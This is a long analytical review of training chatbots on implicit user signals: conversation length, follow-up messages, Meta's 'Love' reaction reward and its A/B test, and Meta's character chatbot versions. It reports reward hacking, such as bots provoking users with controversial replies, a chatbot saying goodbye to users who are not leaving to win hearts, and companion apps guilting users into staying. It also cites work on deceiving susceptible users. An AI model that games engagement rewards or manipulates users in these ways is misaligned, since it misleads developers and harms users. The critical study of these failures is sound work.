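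Mean conversation length is also less reliable than it sounds. Half of the conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, while about one in a thousand had more than 5,000, so a few people can determine the average. The company therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This makes the average stable, but if a better chatbot extends a conversation from 90 messages to 110, that conversation drops out of the data and the average can fall. Many other conversations stopped at exactly 70 messages because that was the daily limit for people who didn't pay.

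None of these tests measured satisfaction directly. The company collected star ratings and defined the share of four-star replies as a measure, but it doesn't report whether that share changed for any version. Retention is probably a better guide to satisfaction than conversation length, since people who disliked the chatbot had a month to stop using it. The retention advantage also grew over the month, so it didn't come only from a good first impression. But retention figures count people who return out of habit or loneliness along with those who are glad they came back.

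### Interest, confusion and dispute

Conversation length is an ambiguous signal because a bot gets the same reward for a long conversation whether the user is interested, confused or annoyed. Interested users stay to hear more, and annoyed users stay to argue. Confused users ask what the bot meant or repeat a question, as MILABOT's developers suspected when they found that its longest conversations didn't earn the highest scores.

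A user might tell a chatbot their favourite film, and the bot could either ask what they liked about it or call it childish. If 70% of users would answer the question and 80% would respond to the insult because they want to defend the film, a reward model that predicts whether the user replies will correctly score the insult higher. More data wouldn't change this, because the mistake is assuming that a user who replies is satisfied.

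In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. They trained several reward models, each to predict a different reaction, on 3.1 million of its replies and the messages that followed them. For each test conversation, BlenderBot wrote 20 replies and the researchers kept the one with the highest predicted reaction.

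Crowdworkers then compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and GPT-3.5 checked them for various traits. In the table, the crowdworkers' preference is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| Predicted reaction | Crowdworkers' preference | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
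| User replies at all | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Neutral or positive reply of 5 words or more | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Positive reply of 5 words or more | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting the bot's replies for whether users answered at all produced the highest share of controversial replies and did not increase crowdworkers' preference for the bot. Selecting for joy halved the share of controversial replies. Pang and colleagues suggest that rewarding any answer led the bot to provoke people into answering.

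The evidence is stronger for the improvement than for the harm. Each percentage comes from 200 replies. By a rough calculation that treats the samples as independent, a fall in controversial replies from 17% to 8.5% has a p-value of about 0.01, and a rise from 17% to 24.5% has a p-value of about 0.06. The differences in unfriendliness are all small enough to be due to chance. Selecting for user replies of at least 20 words did best with the crowdworkers and left the rate of controversial replies unchanged, perhaps because people write that much mainly when they have something to say.

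The researchers in this study tried to predict how many more turns or words a user would contribute, but their models were right less than 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They therefore used the user's next message instead of optimising conversation length. The length of a conversation apparently depends very little on any one reply, which helps explain why it is such a noisy reward for teaching a bot what to write.

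The researchers also didn't give the new versions to BlenderBot's users. Instead, crowdworkers judged single replies, and their instructions defined a good reply as sensible, engaging and friendly, which favours rewards for joy. Someone who wants to talk about an injustice may prefer a bot that can discuss it. The researchers acknowledge that fewer controversial replies could also mean fewer serious conversations.

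Every one of these rewards made the bot ask for information more often, and some replies asked about things unrelated to the conversation. Questions are an easy way to get an answer, and a bot trained with plain Q-learning at MIT had already learned to use them this way. The problem still occurs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model on tasks in which a simulated user withheld details, so the model had to ask for them. Afterwards, it asked unnecessary questions in other conversations too. Its developers reduced this by penalising needless follow-up questions and asking instead of answering, with the size of each penalty based on how often its detector agreed with human labels.

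A chatbot can also prolong a conversation by making it awkward to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used a language model to pose as a user on companion apps, including Replika and Character.ai, and examined how the companions responded to a goodbye. Their tactics included implying that the user's departure would hurt the companion and pressing the user with questions. These findings don't establish that the companies trained their chatbots to do this, but a reward for continuing the conversation would favour such replies whenever they kept the user talking, even if the user stayed out of guilt.

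### What users write next

The content of a user's next message gives much more information than whether the user replied. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that language models should learn directly from such messages. They used a language model to sort users' messages into types, drawing on WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT.

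| Type of message | Share of all user messages |
| --- | --- |
| Opening request | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

Feedback on a failed attempt is about twenty times as common as praise. It also becomes more common as the conversation goes on, and after the fifth turn, 83% of messages were further attempts with feedback. In a long conversation with a general assistant, then, the user often still hasn't got what they asked for. Rewarding length there would favour answers that need correcting, even though length might pass for a measure of enjoyment on a companion app.

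Jin and colleagues tried two ways of learning from WildChat. In *user-guided rewrites*, a model revises the reply that drew the feedback, for example by adding statistics the user asked for. The researchers then train the model to prefer the revision to the original using direct preference optimisation, which makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one without a separate round of reinforcement learning. In *user-based rewards*, a language model summarises what each user seems to like, a reward model uses the summary to score 64 candidate replies, and training favours the highest-scoring candidate over the lowest.

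Another language model, OpenAI's o3, played the part of the user and compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, won 32.5% of comparisons. It won 52.0% after training on user-guided rewrites and 51.3% after training on user-based rewards. Ten people each compared 50 pairs of replies and preferred the two trained models to the starting one 73% and 74% of the time.

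The users' feedback accounts for only about 6 of the 19.5 points gained. As a control, the researchers had a model write new replies without seeing the old reply or the feedback, and trained on those instead. That version won 46.3%, so about 14 points came from training on fresh replies to real requests. The ten people didn't compare the trained models with this control. The feedback also added little on two standard benchmarks judged by GPT-4 Turbo. User-guided rewrites scored 35.2 against the control's 34.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-adjusted), and 51.2 against 50.0 on Arena-Hard.

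To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the team kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new replies around them. A complaint in the training data is therefore paired with a reply that the user never saw. Filtering raised the gain for user-guided rewrites from 2.5 to 23.4 points in the comparisons by o3. Part of the filter used the reward model, given the user's summary, to score rewrites and discarded any that scored below the original. This removes harmful or confused feedback, but it also removes feedback that is right when the reward model is wrong, which is the feedback a developer can learn the most from.

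*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) scores a user's follow-up message more simply, by looking for keywords. "Redo" and "incorrect" lower the reward, while "thanks" and "continue" raise it. The effect is smaller when it is unclear whether the message is about the last reply. This method takes little compute, but a user might write "continue" either because the answer was good or because it was cut off.

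*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) does without keywords or a reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. The method asks the model how likely each word of its answer would have been if it had known about the objection, and compares this with the original probability:

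signal for a word = log(probability with the follow-up in view) − log(probability without it).

If the probability of "water" falls from 0.50 to 0.05, its signal is −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in that position. The probability of "YES" doesn't change, so training leaves that word alone. This method gives credit or blame to single words, which no rating of a whole conversation can do. But it depends on the model interpreting the objection correctly. If the model mistakes a joke for a complaint, it will train on a wrong signal.

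### How noisy the feedback is

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, were less optimistic about such data. They studied WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare language models, and marked feedback by hand in 109 conversations. People agreed fairly well on what counted as feedback (kappa 0.70). GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, found only 36% of the feedback they had marked, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback. A developer who relies on a classifier like this trains on incomplete and partly incorrect feedback data.

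The messages that led users to praise a reply were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS they were also of lower quality. When the researchers read them, they found users congratulating the model for complying with requests that it should have refused. The praise accurately reflected these users' satisfaction, but rewarding every praised reply would train the model to be easier to misuse.

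Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised replies, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained two small models on the results. Both models scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, when the rewrites used WildChat's complaints than when they were done from scratch. But using the complaints lowered scores on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users. One model's score fell from 51.7 to 31.8 and the other's from 28.0 to 23.4. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely.

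Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that the feedback is useful and the evaluation is at fault. Besides presenting evidence that AI judges often miss corrections, they measured how often a revision fixed the user's complaint in real conversations. A large model succeeded 89% of the time when it was given the complaint and 70% when it wasn't. For a small model, the rates were 53% and 26%.

This test favours revisions made with feedback, since it measures whether a revision dealt with a complaint, and only one of the two versions was written with that complaint available. It also relies on the automatic check that agreed poorly with people on real conversations. The tests with planted errors are more convincing, and they also found a benefit. The large model fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without. So feedback does help a model repair the reply in question. These tests did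 not measure whether training on many such repairs improves replies to other people, which is the question the fall on WildBench concerns.

One obstacle is that a complaint may apply only to the person who made it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. A model that generalised from this request would start giving everyone vegan recipes. They estimate that only 48% of the feedback in real conversations should apply to every user who asks the same question. Jin and colleagues found that 36% of WildChat's users preferred concise answers and 50% preferred expansive ones. They summarise each user's preferences to try to keep such feedback without imposing it on everyone.

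The absence of a reaction is just as hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a copied, liked or shared reply as the result of two conditions:

recorded reaction = user likes the reply × user acts on it,

where each term is 1 or 0. A user who likes a reply but doesn't click anything leaves the same record as one who dislikes it. Suppose 60% of users like a factual answer and 10% of those copy it, while 80% like a remark in casual conversation and 2% of those copy it. The factual answer gets copied 6% of the time and the casual remark 1.6%, so a reward model trained on copying would prefer the less popular reply by a wide margin. Dividing by the rate of acting recovers the right order, 60% and 80%, but a developer has to estimate that rate, because nobody records the people who were pleased and did nothing.

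Follow-up messages suffer less from this problem than clicks do, since users who want a better answer have a reason to ask for one. But they over-represent complaints from people who still think the chatbot can help, because users who have given up write nothing. Jin, Liu, Don-Yehiya and their colleagues also did not return revised replies to the people who had complained about the originals. In all three studies, a language model or a recruited stand-in judged whether those people would have been satisfied.

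## Meta's "Love" reaction as a reward

Meta could test its trained chatbot on real users, unlike the researchers who studied follow-up messages. Users of Meta AI, the company's general assistant, can press and hold a message and choose a heart, which Meta calls a "Love Reaction". Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these hearts, trained the chatbot to score higher on it, and ran an A/B test. The share of messages that got a heart rose by up to 28%, but the version with the largest rise also started saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

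### Choosing the heart

The team wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check that link, it used a logistic regression to relate the share of first-day messages each new user had reacted to with whether that user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. The regression controlled for factors such as how many prompts the user sent and how often they asked for images.

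| Reaction on the first day | Change in the odds of retention for a 10-point rise |
| --- | --- |
| Heart | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

The odds are the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving. An 8% rise in these odds is small, taking a user from a 10% chance of staying to 10.7%. A ten-point difference in hearts is also very large, since the average is one heart per thousand messages.

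The team chose hearts partly because they had the strongest positive association with retention. All three associations are statistically significant, but the paper doesn't test whether the difference between 8% and 5% is. How well a reaction predicts retention also depends on how much it varies between users, which the odds per ten points don't account for.

### Why more hearts may not bring users back

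The regression compares different people, and those who give hearts may differ from others in ways that also affect whether they return. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collects the experience of 15 online platforms, describes this as a general problem in which active users react more and stay longer partly because of traits such as having more free time.

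Controlling for the number of prompts removes some of this difference, but people also use chatbots for different reasons. Suppose users who want company give hearts to 1% of messages, and 40% of these users return, while other users give hearts to 0.05% of messages, and 20% of them return. Hearts would then predict retention across all users. But a version with gushing replies could double the hearts in both groups without increasing retention.

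A good reply might also cause both the heart and the user's return. In that case, better replies would increase both hearts and retention, but other ways of getting hearts would not increase retention. Hearts could stand in for retention only if a change to the chatbot affected retention entirely through whatever hearts measure. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) gives roughly this condition for a valid substitute.

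Even if the association were entirely causal, it would predict almost no retention benefit in the A/B test. A 28% rise takes the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128%, an increase of 0.028 percentage points. If the odds of retention rise by 8% for every ten points, this increase would raise them by about 0.02%. If 10% of users normally stayed, Meta would need around two billion users per version for that difference to reach twice its standard error. The true effect could be much larger if hearts are a rare sign of satisfaction that many more users feel, or it could be zero or negative. The regression can't distinguish these possibilities.

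Such an association is still a reasonable basis for choosing which signal to test. Sigerson and colleagues report that two organisations had built substitutes for long-term outcomes from this kind of data, and that launch decisions based on these substitutes mostly matched those they would have made from the outcomes themselves. But those organisations had checked their substitutes against experiments, and the paper on hearts reports no such check for retention.

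### A model that predicts hearts

The team trained its reward model, P[Love], on a million messages, of which 100,000 had hearts. Collecting that many hearts would take roughly 100 million ordinary messages. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, and the chatbot's reply. The label was 1 if the user gave the reply a heart and 0 if not. P[Love] started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open language model.

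As with copied replies, a 0 doesn't mean the user disliked the message. Some kinds of conversation also draw more reactions than others, and hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. Han and colleagues didn't correct for this. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* later proposed a correction that separately estimates how likely users are to like a reply and how likely they are to react at all.

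On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. As with MILABOT's predictor of user scores, some of this accuracy may come from the earlier conversation instead of the quality of the reply. A user who has just thanked the chatbot is probably more likely to give a heart, whatever the chatbot says next.

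The researchers recognised this problem and tested whether a model trained on separate conversations could learn to compare two replies to the same prompt. They took a public dataset of paired replies, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they had rejected it. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at choosing between pairs than one trained in the usual way.

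This result offers only limited reassurance about P[Love]. The researchers picked a reply from each pair at random, so every prompt was equally likely to have a 1 or a 0, and the model had to use the reply to predict the label. Hearts depend heavily on the type of conversation, so P[Love] could learn to predict them from the prompt instead of the reply.

P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely give a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward. P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, even though users often gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. The researchers concluded that P[Love] would probably be useful only for improving tone or style.

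### Predicting the hearts of earlier chatbots

Before training on P[Love], the team checked whether its scores could have predicted the results of past A/B tests. They took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on Love reactions, and used P[Love] to score their replies to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of Love reactions that Meta had measured among users.

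With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, but even at the low end, P[Love] does far better than the proxies that failed to rank MILABOT's policies. Much of the difference comes from averaging over thousands of replies, which cancels most of the noise in single reactions.

Meta removed the numbers from its graph of the ten versions, so readers can't tell how much their "Love" rates differed. If one or two versions had unusually high or low rates, they could account for most of the correlation. The comparison also used past tests, so P[Love] may have been trained on messages from some of the same versions. Han and colleagues caution that not every signal is this predictable and that retention is much harder to model.

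They propose using P[Love] to block releases that would lower the heart rate, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. The back-test supports this use well. Training a chatbot to raise the score is riskier, because it can produce replies unlike any from the ten earlier versions.

### Training on three rewards

The team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used weights of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both learned from annotators' preferences. The weight on P[Love] was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. Training used repeated rounds of best-of-4 with a KL penalty.

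Xu, Helenowski and colleagues introduced the method in *The Perfect Blend* (2024). They objected to adding all rewards into one score for every prompt. A mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness, for example, may suit ordinary questions but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. They instead gave each task its own prompts and reward model, and added "judges", which are rules or language models that check each reply for known faults, such as refusing a harmless request. A reply that fails a check doesn't count as a success, however high its reward.

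Han and colleagues used a variant of this method, with separate prompts for helpfulness, safety and hearts. If only P[Love] scores the replies to the heart prompts, a charming but useless reply gets no penalty for being unhelpful. For future work, the researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

### What changed in the A/B test

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the rates of "Love" reactions from live users with the team's other measurements. The reward scores and the rates of safety violations and false refusals come from fixed sets of prompts.

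| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

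The rate of Love reactions rose by 9.7% in the moderate version (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 18.7%) and by 28% in the aggressive one (18.7% to 37.4%). These published intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned whole users to versions and one user can leave many reactions. If accounting for this raised the variance by 17%, the moderate version's gain would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The aggressive version's gain would remain significant even if the variance rose almost ninefold.

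P[Love] also predicted these gains fairly well. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, somewhat more than the heart rate but within both confidence intervals. So there is no clear sign of over-optimisation if the target is the number of hearts, but these results don't show whether the chatbot improved in other ways.

On helpfulness, the reward model's answer was no. Han and colleagues report falls of 4% and 16%, but percentages are misleading here because this kind of score has no natural zero. The model learned from pairs of replies, and a gap of d between two scores means that it expects annotators to prefer the higher-scoring reply with probability

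1 ÷ (1 + e^−d).

The gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 therefore correspond to annotators preferring the baseline's reply about 52% and 56% of the time. The first loss is very small and the second is noticeable, although an average can hide a few very bad replies among many good ones.

The researchers had found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated, but training for more hearts lowered the helpfulness score. They attribute this to a fixed training budget, in which more effort on one reward leaves less for the others. If the reward weights determine how that budget is divided, helpfulness got 70% of it in the baseline and 54% in the aggressive version. Part of the drop may therefore come from less training on helpfulness rather than from a conflict between being helpful and earning hearts.

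Safety violations rose by 1.4 points in the moderate version and 1.3 in the aggressive one, so tripling the weight on hearts added no further violations. The paper doesn't give margins of error for these figures, and some or all of the rise could be chance.

### Farewells and fewer questions

When the researchers read the replies, the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Average length changed by no more than 2%, partly because the team had made sure that longer replies did not score much higher on P[Love].

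The aggressive version also overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", especially in response to unclear prompts. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time.

The likely cause is that people often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The user's decision to leave probably led to both the farewell and the heart, but P[Love] captured only the correlation between them. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, later found that users of Meta's character chatbots also often gave a thumbs-up as they left. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar problem with notifications. Activity after 7 days may predict activity after 60, but a company can destroy that correlation by sending a notification every seven days to raise 7-day activity.

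Han and colleagues classify only the aggressive version as visibly hacking its reward, because the moderate version didn't repeat its farewells. But the moderate version answered one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting, and "bye" was almost three times as common in its replies as in the baseline's. With a third of the aggressive version's weight on hearts, the moderate version had 35% of the gain in hearts but 62% of the increase in farewells.

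Both trained versions also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. By contrast, BlenderBot asked for information more often when researchers rewarded it for getting an answer. Some users would probably welcome fewer questions like "How can I help you further?", while others would miss being asked about their bad day. Neither reward shows which change is better, because users may answer a question or react to a farewell with a heart even if they didn't want the question or the farewell.

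### Did users like the chatbot more?

The added farewells probably explain only a small part of the 28% increase in hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. If each added "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, that rise would increase the heart rate by about 2%. Even 2% may be an overestimate, since a farewell to someone who isn't leaving is probably less welcome than the ones in the training data.

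The change in tone is a more likely explanation. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth is part of what people want from the chatbot. Real users gave the Love reactions without pay or instructions, and random assignment means the new versions caused the increase. Many users in these conversations may well have enjoyed the warmer chatbot more.

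But the live test measured the same reaction that the team had trained the chatbot to elicit. A chatbot that ended every message by asking for a heart could also raise both its P[Love] score and its live heart rate. The A/B test therefore confirms that P[Love] predicts hearts, but adds little evidence that hearts measure satisfaction. The paper's main evidence for that is the retention regression. Han and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that they aren't directly optimising satisfaction, but later call hearts "a solid proxy" for it.

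Users also give hearts to very few messages. The aggressive version earned about 280 more per million, but its new tone also affected the 998,720 messages per million that got no heart. Someone who found the cheerfulness irritating while asking about a tax form would have left no heart under either version. Thumbs-down reactions, which the team had used in its retention analysis, might have revealed some of this irritation, but the paper doesn't report them, retention, or conversation length for the A/B test.

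Training on the reactions of a small minority could cause worse problems than needless farewells. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that it gives a model an incentive to manipulate or deceive the users susceptible to such tactics. They studied this with simulated users, and Meta's researchers don't report finding it in their chatbot. But a higher rate of "Love" reactions would not rule it out, because successful manipulation would also earn them.

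The experiment gives good evidence that the chatbot became more endearing to some users, but much weaker evidence that it satisfied users in general. Measuring retention in the same A/B test would have helped. If each user sent ten prompts on average, each version had at least 100,000 users, enough to detect a change of about 0.3 percentage points in a 10% retention rate.

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained Ash, a mental health chatbot, on a weighted combination of 26 predicted behaviours, including users' insights, complaints and return visits. In a three-week A/B test with about 6,700 users per version, one-day retention was 2.15 percentage points higher with the trained version, and seven-day retention was 2.60 points higher. Its users also expressed more appreciation and more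 insights.

Retention also has weaknesses as a target. In simulated conversations, Zhu and colleagues found that choosing replies only by how likely users were to agree with the chatbot produced 95% of the gain in predicted retention that the combined reward did. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages and mentioned less distress. The researchers interpreted this as users disclosing less rather than feeling better.

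## Meta's character chatbots: a version whose reward rose while engagement fell

In its test of the "Love" reaction, Meta measured the same reaction from live users that it had trained the chatbot to earn. Another team at the company trained chatbots mainly on the preferences of paid annotators, then measured how much real users talked to them. These chatbots play characters that people create and share, and users chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Nie and colleagues describe the 15 versions of the underlying language model that the team built from early 2024 to spring 2025. In the reward model's scores on users' conversations, version 12 beat its predecessor by a wider margin than any other version did, yet users talked to version 12 slightly less.

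### How the team built each version

The team released a new version every two to six weeks and repeated roughly the same steps each time:

1. It collected recent conversations, some from users and some from staff and contractors who tried out characters on an internal site.
2. Annotators compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. Some read a finished conversation, and others chatted with the character themselves.
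3. The team trained reward models to predict these choices. A *pointwise* model scores each reply separately, while a *pairwise* model reads both replies and picks one.
4. Language models wrote several replies to recent user messages. The highest-scoring reply went into the training data if its score was high enough.
5. Starting from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the team trained a model on these replies and other data. It then used reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty, to raise the pointwise score.
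6. The team compared the result with the previous version offline, then in an A/B test.

The main offline measure was the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the reward model ranks the new version's reply above the old version's. A rate of 50% means no change.

Before the public launch in July 2024, annotators also compared successive versions directly. They preferred the new version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while its win rate under the reward model was 53.6% to 57.6%. On average, the new version's margin over 50% was 6.3 points under the reward model and 1.3 points among annotators. Part of this gap arises because a reply with a slightly higher score counts as a full win, while annotators who see little difference split almost evenly. A reward-model win rate of 57% could still correspond to an improvement that people barely noticed.

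### Breadth and depth

In each A/B test, the team typically gave the new version to 10% of traffic and the current version to another 10%, and compared them over seven days. It used two measures:

breadth = average, over all users in the group, of (days on which the user engaged ÷ days in the test)

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who engaged at all.

The paper doesn't define engagement exactly, but its examples are whether a user takes part on a given day and how many messages they send. The results are percentage changes from the current version.

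Depth can rise because light users leave. Suppose 500 users send 2 messages each and 500 send 20, so depth is 11 messages per user. If a new version drives away 200 of the light users and changes nothing else, depth rises by about 20% to 13.25, although the total number of messages falls. Breadth would also fall in this case, so it is useful to report both.

Engagement is also only a proxy for satisfaction, with the same weaknesses as conversation length and retention, and more use may not be good for people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of companion chatbots over time and found that sustained use was associated with lower well-being later. The associations were very small (standardised effects of −0.02 to −0.03), and the study was observational, so chatbot use may not have caused the lower well-being. *Position* (2026) argues for surveying users again days or weeks later,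 with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Meta's team reports no such survey, so its tests can show only whether a higher reward led to more engagement.

### Eight versions after launch

The table gives the results for the eight versions released after launch, with approximate 95% margins of error. The win rates come from the pointwise reward model.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
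| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −0.38 ± 1.3% | +3.5 ± 4.4% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.73 ± 1.0% | +1.4 ± 4.5% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09 ± 1.2% | +3.8 ± 3.5% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.47 ± 1.0% | +18.2 ± 2.5% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05 ± 0.4% | −2.9 ± 2.7% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12 ± 0.6% | +19.4 ± 2.3% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8 ± 2.4% | +11.2 ± 3.9% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41 ± 0.5% | +5.0 ± 1.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

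Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures. By their own figures, six did, because version 8 had slightly lower breadth. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically significant gains in both.

Some of these gains came from adding pictures rather than from training on the reward. Version 9 let users ask a character for pictures, and in a separate comparison with a text-only version, this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as version 9 gained in total. In version 10, characters began to send pictures without being asked, and the team considers this the main reason for that version's gain.

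Across the eight versions, the win rate on user traffic correlated at only about 0.1 with the change in depth and about 0.5 with the change in breadth. Without version 12, the correlations rise to about 0.55 and 0.85. These figures are imprecise because there are so few versions, but they show how much one failure can change how useful a proxy appears.

### What went wrong with version 12

The team released version 12 in November 2024, a month after the very successful version 11. The reward model ranked version 12's replies above version 11's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal traffic. In the A/B test, engagement breadth didn't change and engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

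The fall is small and uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from about −5.6% to −0.2%, and among 16 results (two for each version) one marginal fall could easily be chance. If version 11 was the control, as the team's description implies, depth under version 12 was still about 15% higher than under version 10, so version 12 kept most of version 11's gain. The stronger evidence of failure is that version 12 had the highest win rate of any version but no measurable improvement in either breadth or depth.

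The team concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the user traffic on which the reward model had been trained. Reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot toward replies unlike those that annotators had compared, and the reward model's scores for such replies were unreliable. The low win rate on internal traffic supports this explanation, since a general improvement in quality should have appeared in both sets of conversations. The paper is less clear about what the two rates represent. The main text describes them as results on two kinds of traffic, but a figure caption attributes them to reward models trained on two kinds of traffic.

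An obvious check would have been to have annotators compare versions 11 and 12, but the paper gives no such comparison for any version after launch. A preference for version 11 would have meant that the reward model mispredicted annotators' choices, and more annotations would help with that. If annotators had preferred version 12, the reward model was right about them, but their idea of an engaging reply didn't match what kept users talking, which more annotations wouldn't fix.

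The team cites "failure of the V12 experiment" when explaining why it later kept predictions of user reactions out of reinforcement learning. This suggests that version 12's reward may have included those predictions, though the main account of the failure doesn't mention it.

### How far one failure supports a 65% limit

After version 12, the team adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. It also began to treat a large difference between the user and internal rates as a warning.

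The team's results don't support a limit of 65% on user traffic. Versions 11, 12 and 14 exceeded it, and versions 11 and 14, which it would have blocked, had the two largest gains in breadth. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14's rate was 68.1%. They may have had the pairwise model in mind, which put version 14 at 64.0% and version 12 at 66.8%. Elsewhere they give the limit as 70%, which does separate version 12 from the rest, though by less than a point.

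One failure isn't enough to establish where a limit should be. Even if win rates had nothing to do with failure, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the failed version had the highest of the eight rates. The return to growth in version 13 doesn't confirm the rule either, because the team also changed its annotation guidelines, its training data and perhaps its reward at the same time.

The internal win rate separates the versions better. All five versions with a rate of 57% or more had significant gains in breadth, and the three with rates of about 50% or less did not. Version 12 also has the largest difference between the two rates, at 27 points compared with at most 11 for any other version. Both patterns are easier to find after the results are known, so they would need testing on later versions. But they fit the team's explanation, and a developer can compute the internal win rate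 and the difference before any users try a new version.

It is also difficult to judge from a win rate how strongly a developer has optimised. If a company left its chatbot unchanged but drew two replies each time and sent the higher-scoring one, this best-of-2 version would win 66.7% of comparisons with the old one, which is above Meta's limit. In general, best-of-n wins n ÷ (n + 1) of comparisons under its own reward model, as *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes, because a single new reply has a 1 in n + 1 chance of outscoring all n others. Version 12's rate of 70.7% lies between best-of-2 and best-of-3.

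Under this formula, Chai Research's best-of-4 and best-of-16 sampling would have win rates of 80% and 94%, yet both lengthened conversations. The danger therefore depends on the reward model's errors as well as the win rate, so a limit that suits Meta's reward model may be too strict or too loose for another.

### The emojis

The team links version 12's failure to emojis. According to the main text, their use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and the team then revised its guidelines and data to reduce it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar problem in the laboratory, where a reward model learned to score apologies highly and the policy apologised so persistently that training collapsed.

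However, the figures in the paper's appendix don't show the surge. Emojis appeared in 20.2% of version 10's replies, 15.9% of version 11's and 16.7% of version 12's, compared with 27.8% of version 1's. There are no figures for later versions. The team may have seen the surge in a different measure, such as the number of emojis per reply, but these figures don't make a convincing case that emojis caused the failure. Version 11 supposedly had the same surge, and it was one of the most successful versions.

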